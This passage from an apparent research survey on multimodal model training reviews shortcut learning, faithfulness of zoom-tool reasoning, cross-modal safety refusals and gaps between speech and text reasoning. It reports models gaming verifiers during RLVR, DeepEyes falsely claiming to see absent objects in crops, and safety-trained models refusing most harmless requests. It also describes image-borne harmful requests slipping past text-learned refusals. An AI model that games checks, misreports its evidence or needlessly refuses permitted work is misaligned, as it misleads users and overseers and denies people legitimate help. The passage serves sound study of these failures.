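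Text models also exploit weak checkers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained with RLVR exploited gaps in the checking program instead of working out the intended rule. These shortcuts became more common as tasks grew more complex and as models used more computation to answer. The training signal alone could induce them.

### A video model that ignores the order of events

Xu trained Qwen3-VL 8B on video questions and tested it repeatedly during training to track a shortcut as it formed. The test had 640 questions about the order or progression of events, each with five options. Xu asked every question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. For a question about what happened first, shuffling should often change the answer.

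Up to about step 16, 75–78% of the answers stayed the same. The share then jumped to about 91% by roughly step 24 and levelled off. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. A developer who tests the model only every 50 steps would miss this change.

Xu also trained versions with a penalty for answers that survive shuffling:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last column in the table is accuracy minus the share of answers that were correct and unchanged.

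| Penalty $\lambda$ | Unchanged after shuffling | Accuracy | Correct, but changed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 17% |

A stronger penalty reduced the model's use of the shortcut, but accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu interprets the drop as the loss of points the model had earned without watching properly. A less favourable explanation is that the reward encouraged some wrong answers. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer in the right format earns 1 − 1 = 0 if the model gives the same answer after the frames are shuffled, whereas a wrong answer in that format earns 0.1. With $\lambda = 2$, the correct answer earns −1. Some questions can be answered from the frames in any order, for instance because one frame shows the outcome, and the model earns more by answering those wrongly.

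The rise from 4% to 17% in the last column could reflect better attention to order or merely less stable answers. The penalty and the test use the same shuffling, so the test mostly confirms that training reduced what the penalty targeted. Reversing the video or replacing it with one that has a different answer would be a more independent test. The shortcut was not entirely new, since shuffling already left three quarters of the answers unchanged at the start.

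The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. Xu resumed training from three checkpoints of the unpenalised run and applied the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ for 50 steps. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the jump and to 74–78% when it began during the jump. When it began after the jump, the share stayed between 78% and 88%. Xu concludes that correction has a critical window.

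Another run from the same study weakens that conclusion. It had the same penalty from the start, yet the share of unchanged answers still climbed to about 89% before falling to 67% over 150 steps. The shortcut formed despite the early penalty and then faded, so a late correction may just need more than 50 steps. All these results come from one model and one kind of penalty, so the exact step numbers are unlikely to apply elsewhere.

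### Rewarding perception

Other methods reward what the model gets from the image as well as the final answer. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) introduces Vision-SR1, in which the model first describes what the image shows and then reasons about it. The description and the reasoning have separate rewards, and the model itself provides the reward for the description.

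One way to check is to hide the image and see whether the description alone is enough to reach the right answer. For the pharmacy chart, "April 40, May 50" would pass, but "a bar chart of sales" would not. The check can still fail if the description includes a guessed answer. According to the paper, the perception reward reduces answers based on language shortcuts, though higher accuracy may sometimes come from better use of those shortcuts.

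Gao and colleagues need no separate description. Their method, DVRP, compares the model's predictions for the original image with its predictions for two altered copies. One copy has patches masked out, and the other has noise added. DVRP adds three terms to the GRPO objective:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta^{\text{orig}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}\big) - \lambda_2 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta^{\text{orig}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{\text{noise}}\big) - \lambda_3 \big(H^{\text{mask}} + H^{\text{noise}}\big)$$

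The first added term rewards the model for changing its predictions when part of the image is missing. The second penalises changes caused by noise alone. If a mask hides the May bar, "25%" should become less likely, but a little grain should make no difference. In the last term, $H$ is the uncertainty of the predictions for each altered copy. Without this term, the model could satisfy the others by spreading its probabilities evenly over all words.

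Qwen2.5-VL 7B's average accuracy on ten mathematical and medical tests was 65.4% with plain GRPO, 68.1% with the masking term, 67.0% with the noise term and 69.7% with the full method. The 3B model improved from 58.2% to 62.3%. These gains are useful, but Ye and colleagues' experiment with gray rectangles shows that higher accuracy doesn't prove a model has learned more from the images.

Like the random crops in mDPO, the random masks can miss the evidence, which rewards the model for changing its predictions when nothing relevant has changed. Too much masking can also remove all the evidence. Masking 60% of the patches worked best for mathematics, but on medical images it scored 71.4%, compared with 74.3% for masking 20%. Gao and colleagues suggest that heavy masking destroys small details such as lesions. They tested only the two model sizes.

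### Cropping and zooming while reasoning

A model can also re-examine part of an image while it reasons. If the print on a medicine box is too small to read, the model writes the coordinates of the label, and software crops and enlarges that region, then adds it to the sequence as a new image. *DeepEyes* (2025) trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions, using selected questions and rewards that encourage the model to use image regions productively.

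DeepEyes was more accurate than its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on two image tests, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It scored 85.6% on V\*, which tests finding small details in large photos, compared with 78.5% for the starting model. On HR-Bench 8K, which uses very high-resolution images, DeepEyes scored 72.6% and the starting model 67.9%.

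But most of the improvement did not depend on zooming. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepEyes and two similar models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, with and without the tool. The models called the tool on more than 94% of questions, but it raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it. When the researchers repeated DeepEyes' training, the model became better at answering from the whole photo, and its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%.

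They then replaced the first crop with one that either contained the object in question or did not, and checked the model's next statement about that object. The table includes their own model, FaithTWI.

| Model | Claimed to see an absent object | Failed to report a visible object |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

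DeepEyes would almost always claim to see the dosage label, even in a crop that shows only bare table. Its transcript looks like a record of the evidence, but users can't rely on it. CodeV made the opposite mistake, even though its training explicitly rewarded zooming in on the right region.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to training questions that don't require zooming. Filtering the questions once, before training, is not enough, because the model gets better at answering without the tool. For FaithTWI, they therefore kept only questions on which the correct crop still helped the current model. For example, they would keep a question that the model gets right in 3 of 10 attempts with the whole photo and in 9 of 10 with the crop added, but drop one that it gets right 9 times without the crop. A small extra reward encourages the model to skip the tool when it can answer reliably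 without it.

FaithTWI reached 90.1% on V\* and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K. Without the tool, it scored 71.5% on HR-Bench 8K, so zooming added 5.8 points, considerably more than in the other three models.

The ablations only partly support the explanation based on training questions. With both the selection and the extra reward removed, FaithTWI still judged 91.9% of the crops correctly, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Removing the supervised warm-up made the results much worse. FaithTWI then reported absent objects as present in 96.3% of cases, nearly as often as DeepEyes. The warm-up had only 1,000 examples, some of which showed the model recovering after a first crop that missed the object.

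## Does safety training on text carry over to images?

Most multimodal models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly from text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) note in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that harmful requests with images are harder to collect, so models typically inherit their safety behaviour from the underlying language model. Apertus 1.5 is an extreme case because its preference and charter stages use only text. A model trained this way may refuse a written question about a lethal dose of painkillers but answer it when part of the meaning is in a photo of the box.

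### The same request with and without an image

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals differ between text and text with images, using 972 pairs of harmful requests from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark. Each pair expresses the same request once in text alone and once in a mixture of text and image. The table shows how many requests each model refused.

| Model | Text alone | Text and image | Change in points |
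|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (open) | 41.6% | 0.6% | −40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (open) | 30.4% | 4.0% | −26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open) | 82.0% | 49.8% | −32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (open) | 76.2% | 49.3% | −27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 83.0% | 57.0% | −26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 69.0% | 46.9% | −22.1 |

The average drop was 31.6 points for the open models and 24.1 for the closed ones. That is not a large difference, and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer of the requests with images than Qwen2.5-VL, an older open-weight model.

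A model might refuse less often because it has not understood what the user wants. To check for this, MMAligner had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compare the two versions of each harmful request, and they judged 97% and 98% of the pairs equivalent, respectively. But these judges saw only the text of the second version, without its image, so the check did not test what the image conveyed. If the text alone expressed the same intent, the models being tested did not need the image to recognise the harm.

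The other check, which is more convincing, used GPT-5.4-mini to classify the answers that the four open models gave when they failed to refuse. On average, 61% of the answers fully addressed the original request, 31% addressed part of it and 7% were off topic. So the models had usually understood the subject, although only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers fully addressed the request.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In a later test on 772 of the same requests with images, LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4% without any added protection. The earlier figure of 0.6% is only six refusals out of the full 972, so the two results can't come from the same procedure. A model can also give a harmless answer without refusing. In the later test, Qwen2.5-VL refused 36.5% of the requests, but the safety classifier Llama Guard classified 86.0% of its answers as harmless.

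In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested larger models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*. The table gives the share of safe responses on standard benchmarks and under attack.

| Model | Benchmarks, text | Benchmarks, with images | Attacks, text | Attacks, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
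| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 31.4% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |

Under attack, all five models did much better with images than with text. The text and image tests contain different requests and attacks, so the results can't show whether images make models safer or whether refusals carry over between text and images. They suggest that closed models aren't safer as a group, since Qwen3-VL, the only one of the five with public weights, came second to GPT-5.2 in both image columns.

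A cleaner experiment keeps the request fixed and changes only the image. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined eight image conditions with three kinds of text across 472 harmful topics. The text was a direct harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in the picture. They tested ten open models, and the refusal rates for seven of them are shown here.

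| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful image | Neutral text, harmful image | Harmless question, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 17.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 5.5% |
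| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 3.5% |

When the text states the harm, most of these models refuse regardless of the picture. When only the picture is harmful, refusal rates range from 10% to 93%. They range from 62% to 100% if the picture contains harmful words instead of a harmful scene, so the models refuse more reliably when the harm is in words, even inside an image. The best results in the third column show that a large gap is avoidable.

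The last column shows over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because something about it resembles a harmful one. Qwen3-VL 8B refused 2.0% of the harmless questions when they had no image and 25.4% when they were paired with an unrelated harmful image.

### What a blank picture does

Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text, not the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and to 655 harmful ones, and tested 17 open models. Five of the models have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off, so there were 22 settings in total.

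A rise in refusals could mean that a model has become better at spotting harm, or just that it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. With $z$ as the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

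The separation $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The threshold $c$ measures how readily the model refuses, and a lower value means more refusals. Without an image, Qwen3-VL 2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives $c \approx -0.52$. With the blank picture it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, so most of the extra refusals were of harmless requests. The threshold fell to about −1.25, and the separation fell from about 1.5 to 1.2.

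The blank picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. An everyday photo had nearly the same effect as the blank picture, while neutral text of the same length usually did not. Adding an image can therefore change how readily a model answers, even if the image is blank.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Five of the models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested refused over 90% of the directly harmful requests in every condition, which left little room for an image to change the result. Their harmless questions were so ordinary that models rarely refused them without a picture. The harmless requests in the blank-picture test are borderline by design, so a small shift in a model's tendency to refuse changes many decisions. It still seems right that refusal depends "primarily" on the text when requests are blatantly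 harmful. But a developer who measures over-refusal on text alone would miss much of the over-refusal in a model like Qwen3-VL 2B.

### Are refusals lost, or just not triggered?

When Zong and colleagues released VLGuard, a dataset of safety examples with images, in 2024, they argued that one explanation is that visual instruction tuning can make a language model forget refusals it learned earlier. The MMAligner team observed this kind of erosion when they further trained models that had received various kinds of safety training, using 1,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data. One group of models refused almost every harmful request with an image before this training, but only 40% afterward.

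Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because it should also reduce refusals of written requests. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision still refused about four fifths of written requests, but at least a third of those refusals disappeared when an image was involved.

The MMAligner team therefore looked for the refusal mechanism inside the models. They recorded the internal vector at the last input token for harmless texts and for harmful texts that the model refused. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, $\hat{d}$. They then took harmless inputs with images and pushed their vectors along this direction until the model refused. The median push over 20 inputs is the boundary $\tau$. For any input $x$ with vector $e(x)$, and with $\mu$ as the average vector of harmless inputs with images, the position relative to the boundary is:

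$$\delta(x) = \langle e(x) - \mu,\; \hat{d}\,\rangle - \tau$$

A positive value means the input is on the side of the boundary where the model should refuse. The boundary was set using harmless texts. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the harmful texts fell on the refusal side, compared with 42.6% of the harmful requests with images. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the figures were 89.0% and 51.9%.

Pushing harmless inputs across the boundary made the four models refuse 68–92% of them. Equally strong pushes in the opposite direction or an unrelated one made them refuse at most 18%. So the mechanism learned from text still works when an image is present, but many harmful requests with images don't activate it. These results show that crossing the boundary is enough to cause a refusal, but they don't prove that the shift in position explains every failure.

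Images can also move a model towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues found that both harmless and harmful images pointed strongly towards refusal in Gemma 3 4B. Zhang, Feng and colleagues isolated the change that a blank picture makes inside Qwen3-VL 8B. Adding that change to 100 harmless written requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, and removing it when the same requests came with the picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A reasonable reading of the three studies is that an image adds an offset to the model's internal state, in a direction that depends on the model.

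Training can determine whether adding a picture makes a model refuse more or less. Zong and colleagues released two versions of LLaVA-1.5 along with VLGuard. Clean was trained on instruction data with the harmful examples removed, and Mixed was also trained on VLGuard's safety examples. Adding a blank picture cut Clean's refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%, but raised Mixed's from 87.2% to 95.4%. The picture also raised Mixed's refusals of harmless requests, from 56.8% to 71.9%. Some of what Mixed learned may have been to refuse more often whenever there is a picture.

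The ability to recognise harm may also be spread across more neurons for images than for text. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for individual neurons that cause refusals. For harmful text, they found 48–130 per model, under 0.01% of the total, and silencing them lowered refusals by 9–33 points. For harmful images, they found zero to nine, and silencing these had no consistent effect. The pattern was the same in models that their developers describe as natively multimodal.

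### Harm in the combination

Sometimes neither the text nor the image in a request is harmful alone. "How many of these can I give my two-year-old?" is an ordinary question if the photo shows strawberries, but answering with a number is dangerous if it shows adult painkillers. Restoring a refusal learned from text won't help much here, because the text contains nothing to refuse and the model has to recognize the danger from the text and image together.

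The benchmark SIUO tests such combinations with 167 prompts. All five models in the January evaluation scored between 87% and 98% on it, and Ma and colleagues concluded that models handle this problem comparatively well. That is probably too optimistic, because the judge, Qwen3Guard, is a text classifier, and an answer such as "two a day" looks harmless without the image of the painkillers. Scores ranged from 65% to 90% on MIS, which requires models to combine several images.

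### Is text-only safety training enough?

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued that developers don't need harmful images for safety training. They updated only the language model, using text-only unlearning, which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely. This greatly reduced harmful answers to attacks involving images. They also found that a dataset's coverage of different harms mattered much more than whether it contained images, and judged the added benefit of multimodal data too small to justify the extra resources.

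Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, replied that the usual tests can't support this conclusion, because the text gives the harm away. They call this visual safety information leakage. If $J$ is a safety judge, $T$ the text and $I$ the image, a harmful pair leaks when the judge reaches the same verdict without the image:

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

Llama Guard classified image-text pairs from four benchmarks, with and without the images. In SafeBench, it labeled 54.8% of the pairs harmful when given both image and text, and 54.4% when given only the text. The difference was below one percentage point in all four benchmarks. A model could therefore refuse the right requests in these benchmarks without using the images.

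VLSBench contains 2,241 pairs without this leak. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions until they sounded harmless, and models and people removed pairs that were mismatched or safe. A response counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning. Late-2024 models did badly. GPT-4o responded safely to 21.4% of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%.

Hu and colleagues then compared text-only and multimodal safety training on both kinds of test.

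| Model and training | SafeBench (text reveals the harm) | VLSBench (text does not) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, no safety training | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| Supervised, text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| Supervised, VLGuard images and text | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| DPO on SPA-VL images and text | 96.6% | 27.0% |
| PPO on SPA-VL images and text | 96.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, no safety training | 87.2% | 13.8% |
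| Supervised, text only | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Supervised, VLGuard images and text | 100% | 78.4% |

The first column shows that text-only training is enough when a request's harm is in the words. This supports Chakraborty and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues agree. The second column shows that text-only training works less well when a model needs the image to recognize the harm, a weakness the older tests could not reveal.

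Text-only training helped Qwen2-VL more than Hu and colleagues' emphasis suggests, achieving about five sixths of the improvement from multimodal training. Some of this apparent transfer could be general caution, because every pair in VLSBench is harmful and a model that added a warning to every answer would score 100%. The comparison also doesn't refute the claim about coverage, because the text and image datasets differ in more than their modality.

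Adding a safety instruction to the prompt, without any training, raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 6.6% to 44.5% on 500 of the pairs. No training method in the table raised that model's score as much. Either the model could recognise some of the dangers when told to look for them, or it just warned more often.

In Hu and colleagues' replication, LLaVA-1.5 repeated itself after unlearning and scored zero on MME and MM-Vet. This is clear evidence against Chakraborty and colleagues' report that unlearning preserved normal abilities. Ordinary supervised training on text did not cause this collapse, and the MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 29.8 to 30.6.

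### Safety examples and the cost in needless refusals

Supervised training on the 2,000 examples in VLGuard's training set almost eliminates harmful answers on some tests. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured its other effects. They trained LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons before answering, on several safety datasets, then counted successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests that look sensitive. One such request shows a basketball game with the words "Shoot!!" and asks whether the sentence is safe.

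| Training of LLaVA-CoT | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| Self-guided training | 1.7% | 55.9% |

After training on VLGuard, the model refused nearly everything in these tests. The paper's text gives an even higher average refusal rate of 97.4%. The low attack rate is therefore little evidence of whether the model can recognise harm. Yao and colleagues' experiments showed that a badly designed reward can also cause over-refusal, but here ordinary supervised examples were enough to cause it.

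MSR-Align and Think-in-Safety train on reasoning written by a stronger model. Yousaf and colleagues suspect that this is part of the problem, because the student copies the teacher's threshold for refusing along with its reasoning. Their self-guided method has the model write its own examples in three steps:

1. The model reasons about a harmful request after a general safety instruction.
2. It revises that reasoning with guidance that identifies the specific harm.
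3. It writes a final answer based on the revised reasoning, with separate guidance on what to decide.

For harmless requests, the model's ordinary answers serve as examples. Supervised training then uses the whole set, with about 4,000 inputs taken from Think-in-Safety.

The third step matters most. With a general instruction alone, attacks on the trained model succeeded 40.5% of the time. Adding guidance on the reasoning lowered this to 29.9%, and adding guidance on the decision lowered it to 1.7%. Apparently, a model can recognize the danger in its reasoning and still answer. The guidance on the decision raised over-refusal on one of the two tests only slightly, from 53.6% to 57.5%.

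The method did better than Think-in-Safety on the same inputs, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests after training, up from less than a third before. On a second model, R1-OneVision, over-refusal rose from 33.4% to 58.7%. General benchmarks don't show this damage. Think-in-Safety raised LLaVA-CoT's over-refusal by 41 points, but the model's average on five general tests fell only from 61.5% to 61.1%.

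### Separate scores for help and harm

SPA-VL uses preference training to make multimodal models safer. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 30,000 of its preference pairs with images, which improved the model's VLSBench results more than training on VLGuard's examples did. PPO improved them more than DPO, but it also lowered the model's MM-Vet score from 29.8 to 17.9, while DPO lowered it only to 27.4. The comparison includes no harmless requests that sound risky, so it is unclear how much of the loss is over-refusal and how much is lost ability.

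A single preference label can hide a conflict. If a user asks for the daily limit on a medicine box, a refusal is harmless but useless. Safe RLHF-V, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2025, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. One model learns a helpfulness reward $r$ and another learns a cost $k$ for harm. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, here set to zero:

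$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y) - \lambda\, k(x, y) \,\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises when the model's answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are well within the limit. Suppose a risky answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harmfulness of 2, and a refusal has a helpfulness of 0 and a harmfulness of −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 0.5, so training favours the answer. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 changes the scores to −1 for the answer and 2 for the refusal, so training favours the refusal.

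For the harmless question about the daily limit, both responses might have a cost of −1, so the helpful one scores higher whatever the weight $\lambda$. This helps prevent over-refusal, provided the cost model can tell the two requests apart. If it gives a high cost to any answer about a photo of medicine, a large $\lambda$ will still produce needless refusals. The limit on cost also applies to the average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. None of the comparisons by Hu, Yousaf, D'Incà and the MMAligner team includes Safe RLHF-V, so its over-refusal can't be compared with that of the methods they tested.

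### Adjusting the model from the inside

MMAligner's remedy follows from its diagnosis. If harmful requests with images end up on the wrong side of an existing boundary, training can move them across it. The method uses 200 pairs of requests and works on a single layer, chosen for how well it separates harmful from harmless text. For harmful requests with images, it minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-\delta(x)})\big] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \delta(x))^2\big]$$

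The first term is large while a request is outside the boundary. The second grows if training pushes the request too far inside, which could damage the model's ability to write coherent answers. Another loss keeps the vectors of harmless requests close to where they were.

The four open models then refused an average of 99.8% of the 772 test requests, compared with 67.3% after supervised training on the same 200 examples. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by less than 2%. On SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday situations that the training did not cover, the average refusal rate rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. After further training on ordinary visual examples, the models still refused 83.0% of harmful requests.

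Over-refusal looks negligible, at no more than 3.3% in any of the four models. But that was measured on ordinary harmless requests, while the tests that exposed VLGuard's problem used requests that look risky. The MMAligner team also limits its claims to harm that a user could express in text. The boundary comes from written requests, so there is no reason to expect it to help with the example of the two-year-old and the painkillers.

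D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS, changes no parameters at all. It finds a refusal direction from text and adjusts the model's internal state while it runs. The difficulty is that an image can already point towards refusal whatever it shows. MARS estimates this shared component by averaging the vectors of randomly coloured images and subtracts it. If the remaining vector $h_c$ still points towards refusal, the method pushes the state further that way:

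$$h' = h + \rho\,\hat{d} \quad \text{if } \langle h_c, \hat{d}\,\rangle > 0, \qquad h' = h \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The size of the push, $\rho$, is the distance from $h_c$ to the average state for refused text or the average state for accepted text, whichever is nearer. This keeps the state in a region that text inputs also occupy.

Without the subtraction, the open model Molmo2 refused to describe 99.2% of safe images, compared with 7.3% for the complete method. The table shows how often the models refused to caption safe and unsafe images.

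| Model | Unsafe images, before → after | Safe images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

MARS raises Qwen3-VL's separation, $d'$, from about 2.0 to 2.8 on these figures, so the model gets better at telling unsafe images from safe ones and doesn't just refuse more often. A competing method, SASA, trains a classifier on the model's internal states. It raised Gemma 3's refusals to 90.0% of unsafe images but also to 71.1% of safe ones, which lowers $d'$ from about 2.2 to 0.7.

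MARS gives some support for text-only training, since it needs no harmful images and its direction also raised refusals on harmful videos. However, captioning is a debatable test of safety because it counts a refusal as success, even though a content moderator or a blind user may have good reason to want a description of a violent photo.

A model that rarely over-refuses on one test may still do so on another. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe images, but with MARS its score on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the loss to modest over-refusal, but it would be a large loss for someone who wants help with a chemistry diagram.

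## How are speech, sound and video handled?

A user might hold up the medicine box and ask aloud, "How many of these can I take?" A transcript keeps only the words. The voice could be a child's, or slurred, or frightened, and a toddler crying in the background might mean the tablets are for someone else. A model that understands some accents better than others also gives those speakers better answers. If the model replies in speech, training also has to cover the voice, pace and pronunciation of the answer.

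Developers can avoid much of this with a cascade, in which one program transcribes the question, a text model answers it, and a third program reads the answer aloud. The text model works as it does with typed questions, but it never receives the speaker's tone or the background sound, and each step adds delay. An end-to-end speech model takes in the sound directly. *X-OPD* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that industry still prefers cascades because end-to-end models reason worse than the text models they are built on.

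### What a spoken question costs

Cao and colleagues gave models the same questions as speech and as text. BIG Bench Audio contains logic problems, Audio MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and VoiceBench covers general requests. The last column shows the average loss relative to Qwen3, the text model from which Alibaba built Qwen3-Omni.

| Model | Question | BIG Bench Audio | Audio MultiChallenge | VoiceBench | Average drop |
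|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Text | 97.7 | 29.3 | 91.0 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | Text | 92.1 | 26.1 | 91.0 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech | 85.7 | 23.6 | 89.2 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni with X-OPD | Text | 96.9 | 28.7 | 91.2 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni with X-OPD | Speech | 93.4 | 28.1 | 89.3 | 3.4% |

About half of Qwen3-Omni's performance loss also occurs with typed questions, so the other half comes from the sound itself. Closed models have the problem too. Gemini 3 Flash scored 10.6% lower on average with speech than with text.

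The gap grows as tasks require more reasoning. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports a gap of 3.1% for the older Qwen2.5-Omni on tasks that need little or moderate reasoning, and 19.7% on harder ones.

Mishearing explains only part of the gap between speech and text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on difficult logic puzzles. Transcribing the recording first raised accuracy by 7.5 points, to 5.3 points below the score with the original text. Transcription errors could account for the remaining 5.3 points, but not for the 7.5 points gained by giving a model words to read. Most of the overall gap came from one type of puzzle, about who is lying, and on a general knowledge test, transcribing first did worse than using the speech model directly. When questions depended partly on how something sounded, speech beat text by 34.3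 points, although some of that came from how the model formatted its answers.

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that speech models pass through a text-like stage internally, where researchers can decode the words being spoken. The paper does not settle why a gap remains between speech and text performance, but suggests three possible causes: errors in this hidden transcription, the computation it uses, or the length of speech sequences. For example, Qwen3-Omni's encoder produces 12.5 vectors per second, so a ten-second question of about 25 words becomes 125 vectors.

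### A teacher that reads the transcript

X-OPD is a form of on-policy distillation in which student and teacher receive the same question in different forms. The student hears the question and writes an answer. The teacher, a text model, reads the transcript and scores each token of that answer. With $S$ for the speech, $T$ for the transcript, $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_\phi$ for the teacher, the score of token $y_t$ is:

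$$A_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid T, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid S, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the user says, "The limit is six a day and I've had two. How many are left?" If the student gives "four" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 90%, the score is +0.41, and training makes "four" more likely. If the student writes "eight", to which it gave 20% and the teacher 2%, the score is −2.30. To preserve the student's skill with text, half of the training objective uses a second score in which the student also reads the transcript.

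Cao and colleagues rewrote 27,847 written prompts in a conversational style and converted them into 232 hours of synthetic speech. They froze the audio encoder and the connector, so only the language model changed. Nearly all of X-OPD's improvement came on the two harder tests. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same prompts made performance worse, with an average drop of 22.8%, and imitating answers written by the text model led to an average drop of 19.6%. Both alternatives used X-OPD's training settings, which may not have suited them.

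The teacher is limited because it reads only text and cannot hear the user's voice. If a user asks about tablets in a panicked voice and the student begins by urging them to call for help, the teacher receives only the calm words and may give that opening a low probability, so training would discourage it. On MMAR, a test of reasoning about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 69.3% with X-OPD and to 60.3% with supervised tuning. The small drop with X-OPD suggests that the model keeps most of its general ability to understand audio, but MMAR is a poor test of whether it still responds to fear in a speaker's voice. The training speech was also synthetic and had no real background noise.

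Reinforcement learning is an alternative to distillation. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-Omni, which then scored 76.8% on spoken questions, slightly above its 76.2% on written ones before training. A distillation baseline reached 72.9%. Accuracy on written questions also rose, to 78.6%, so a small gap between spoken and written questions remained.

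### Qwen3-Omni's Thinker and Talker

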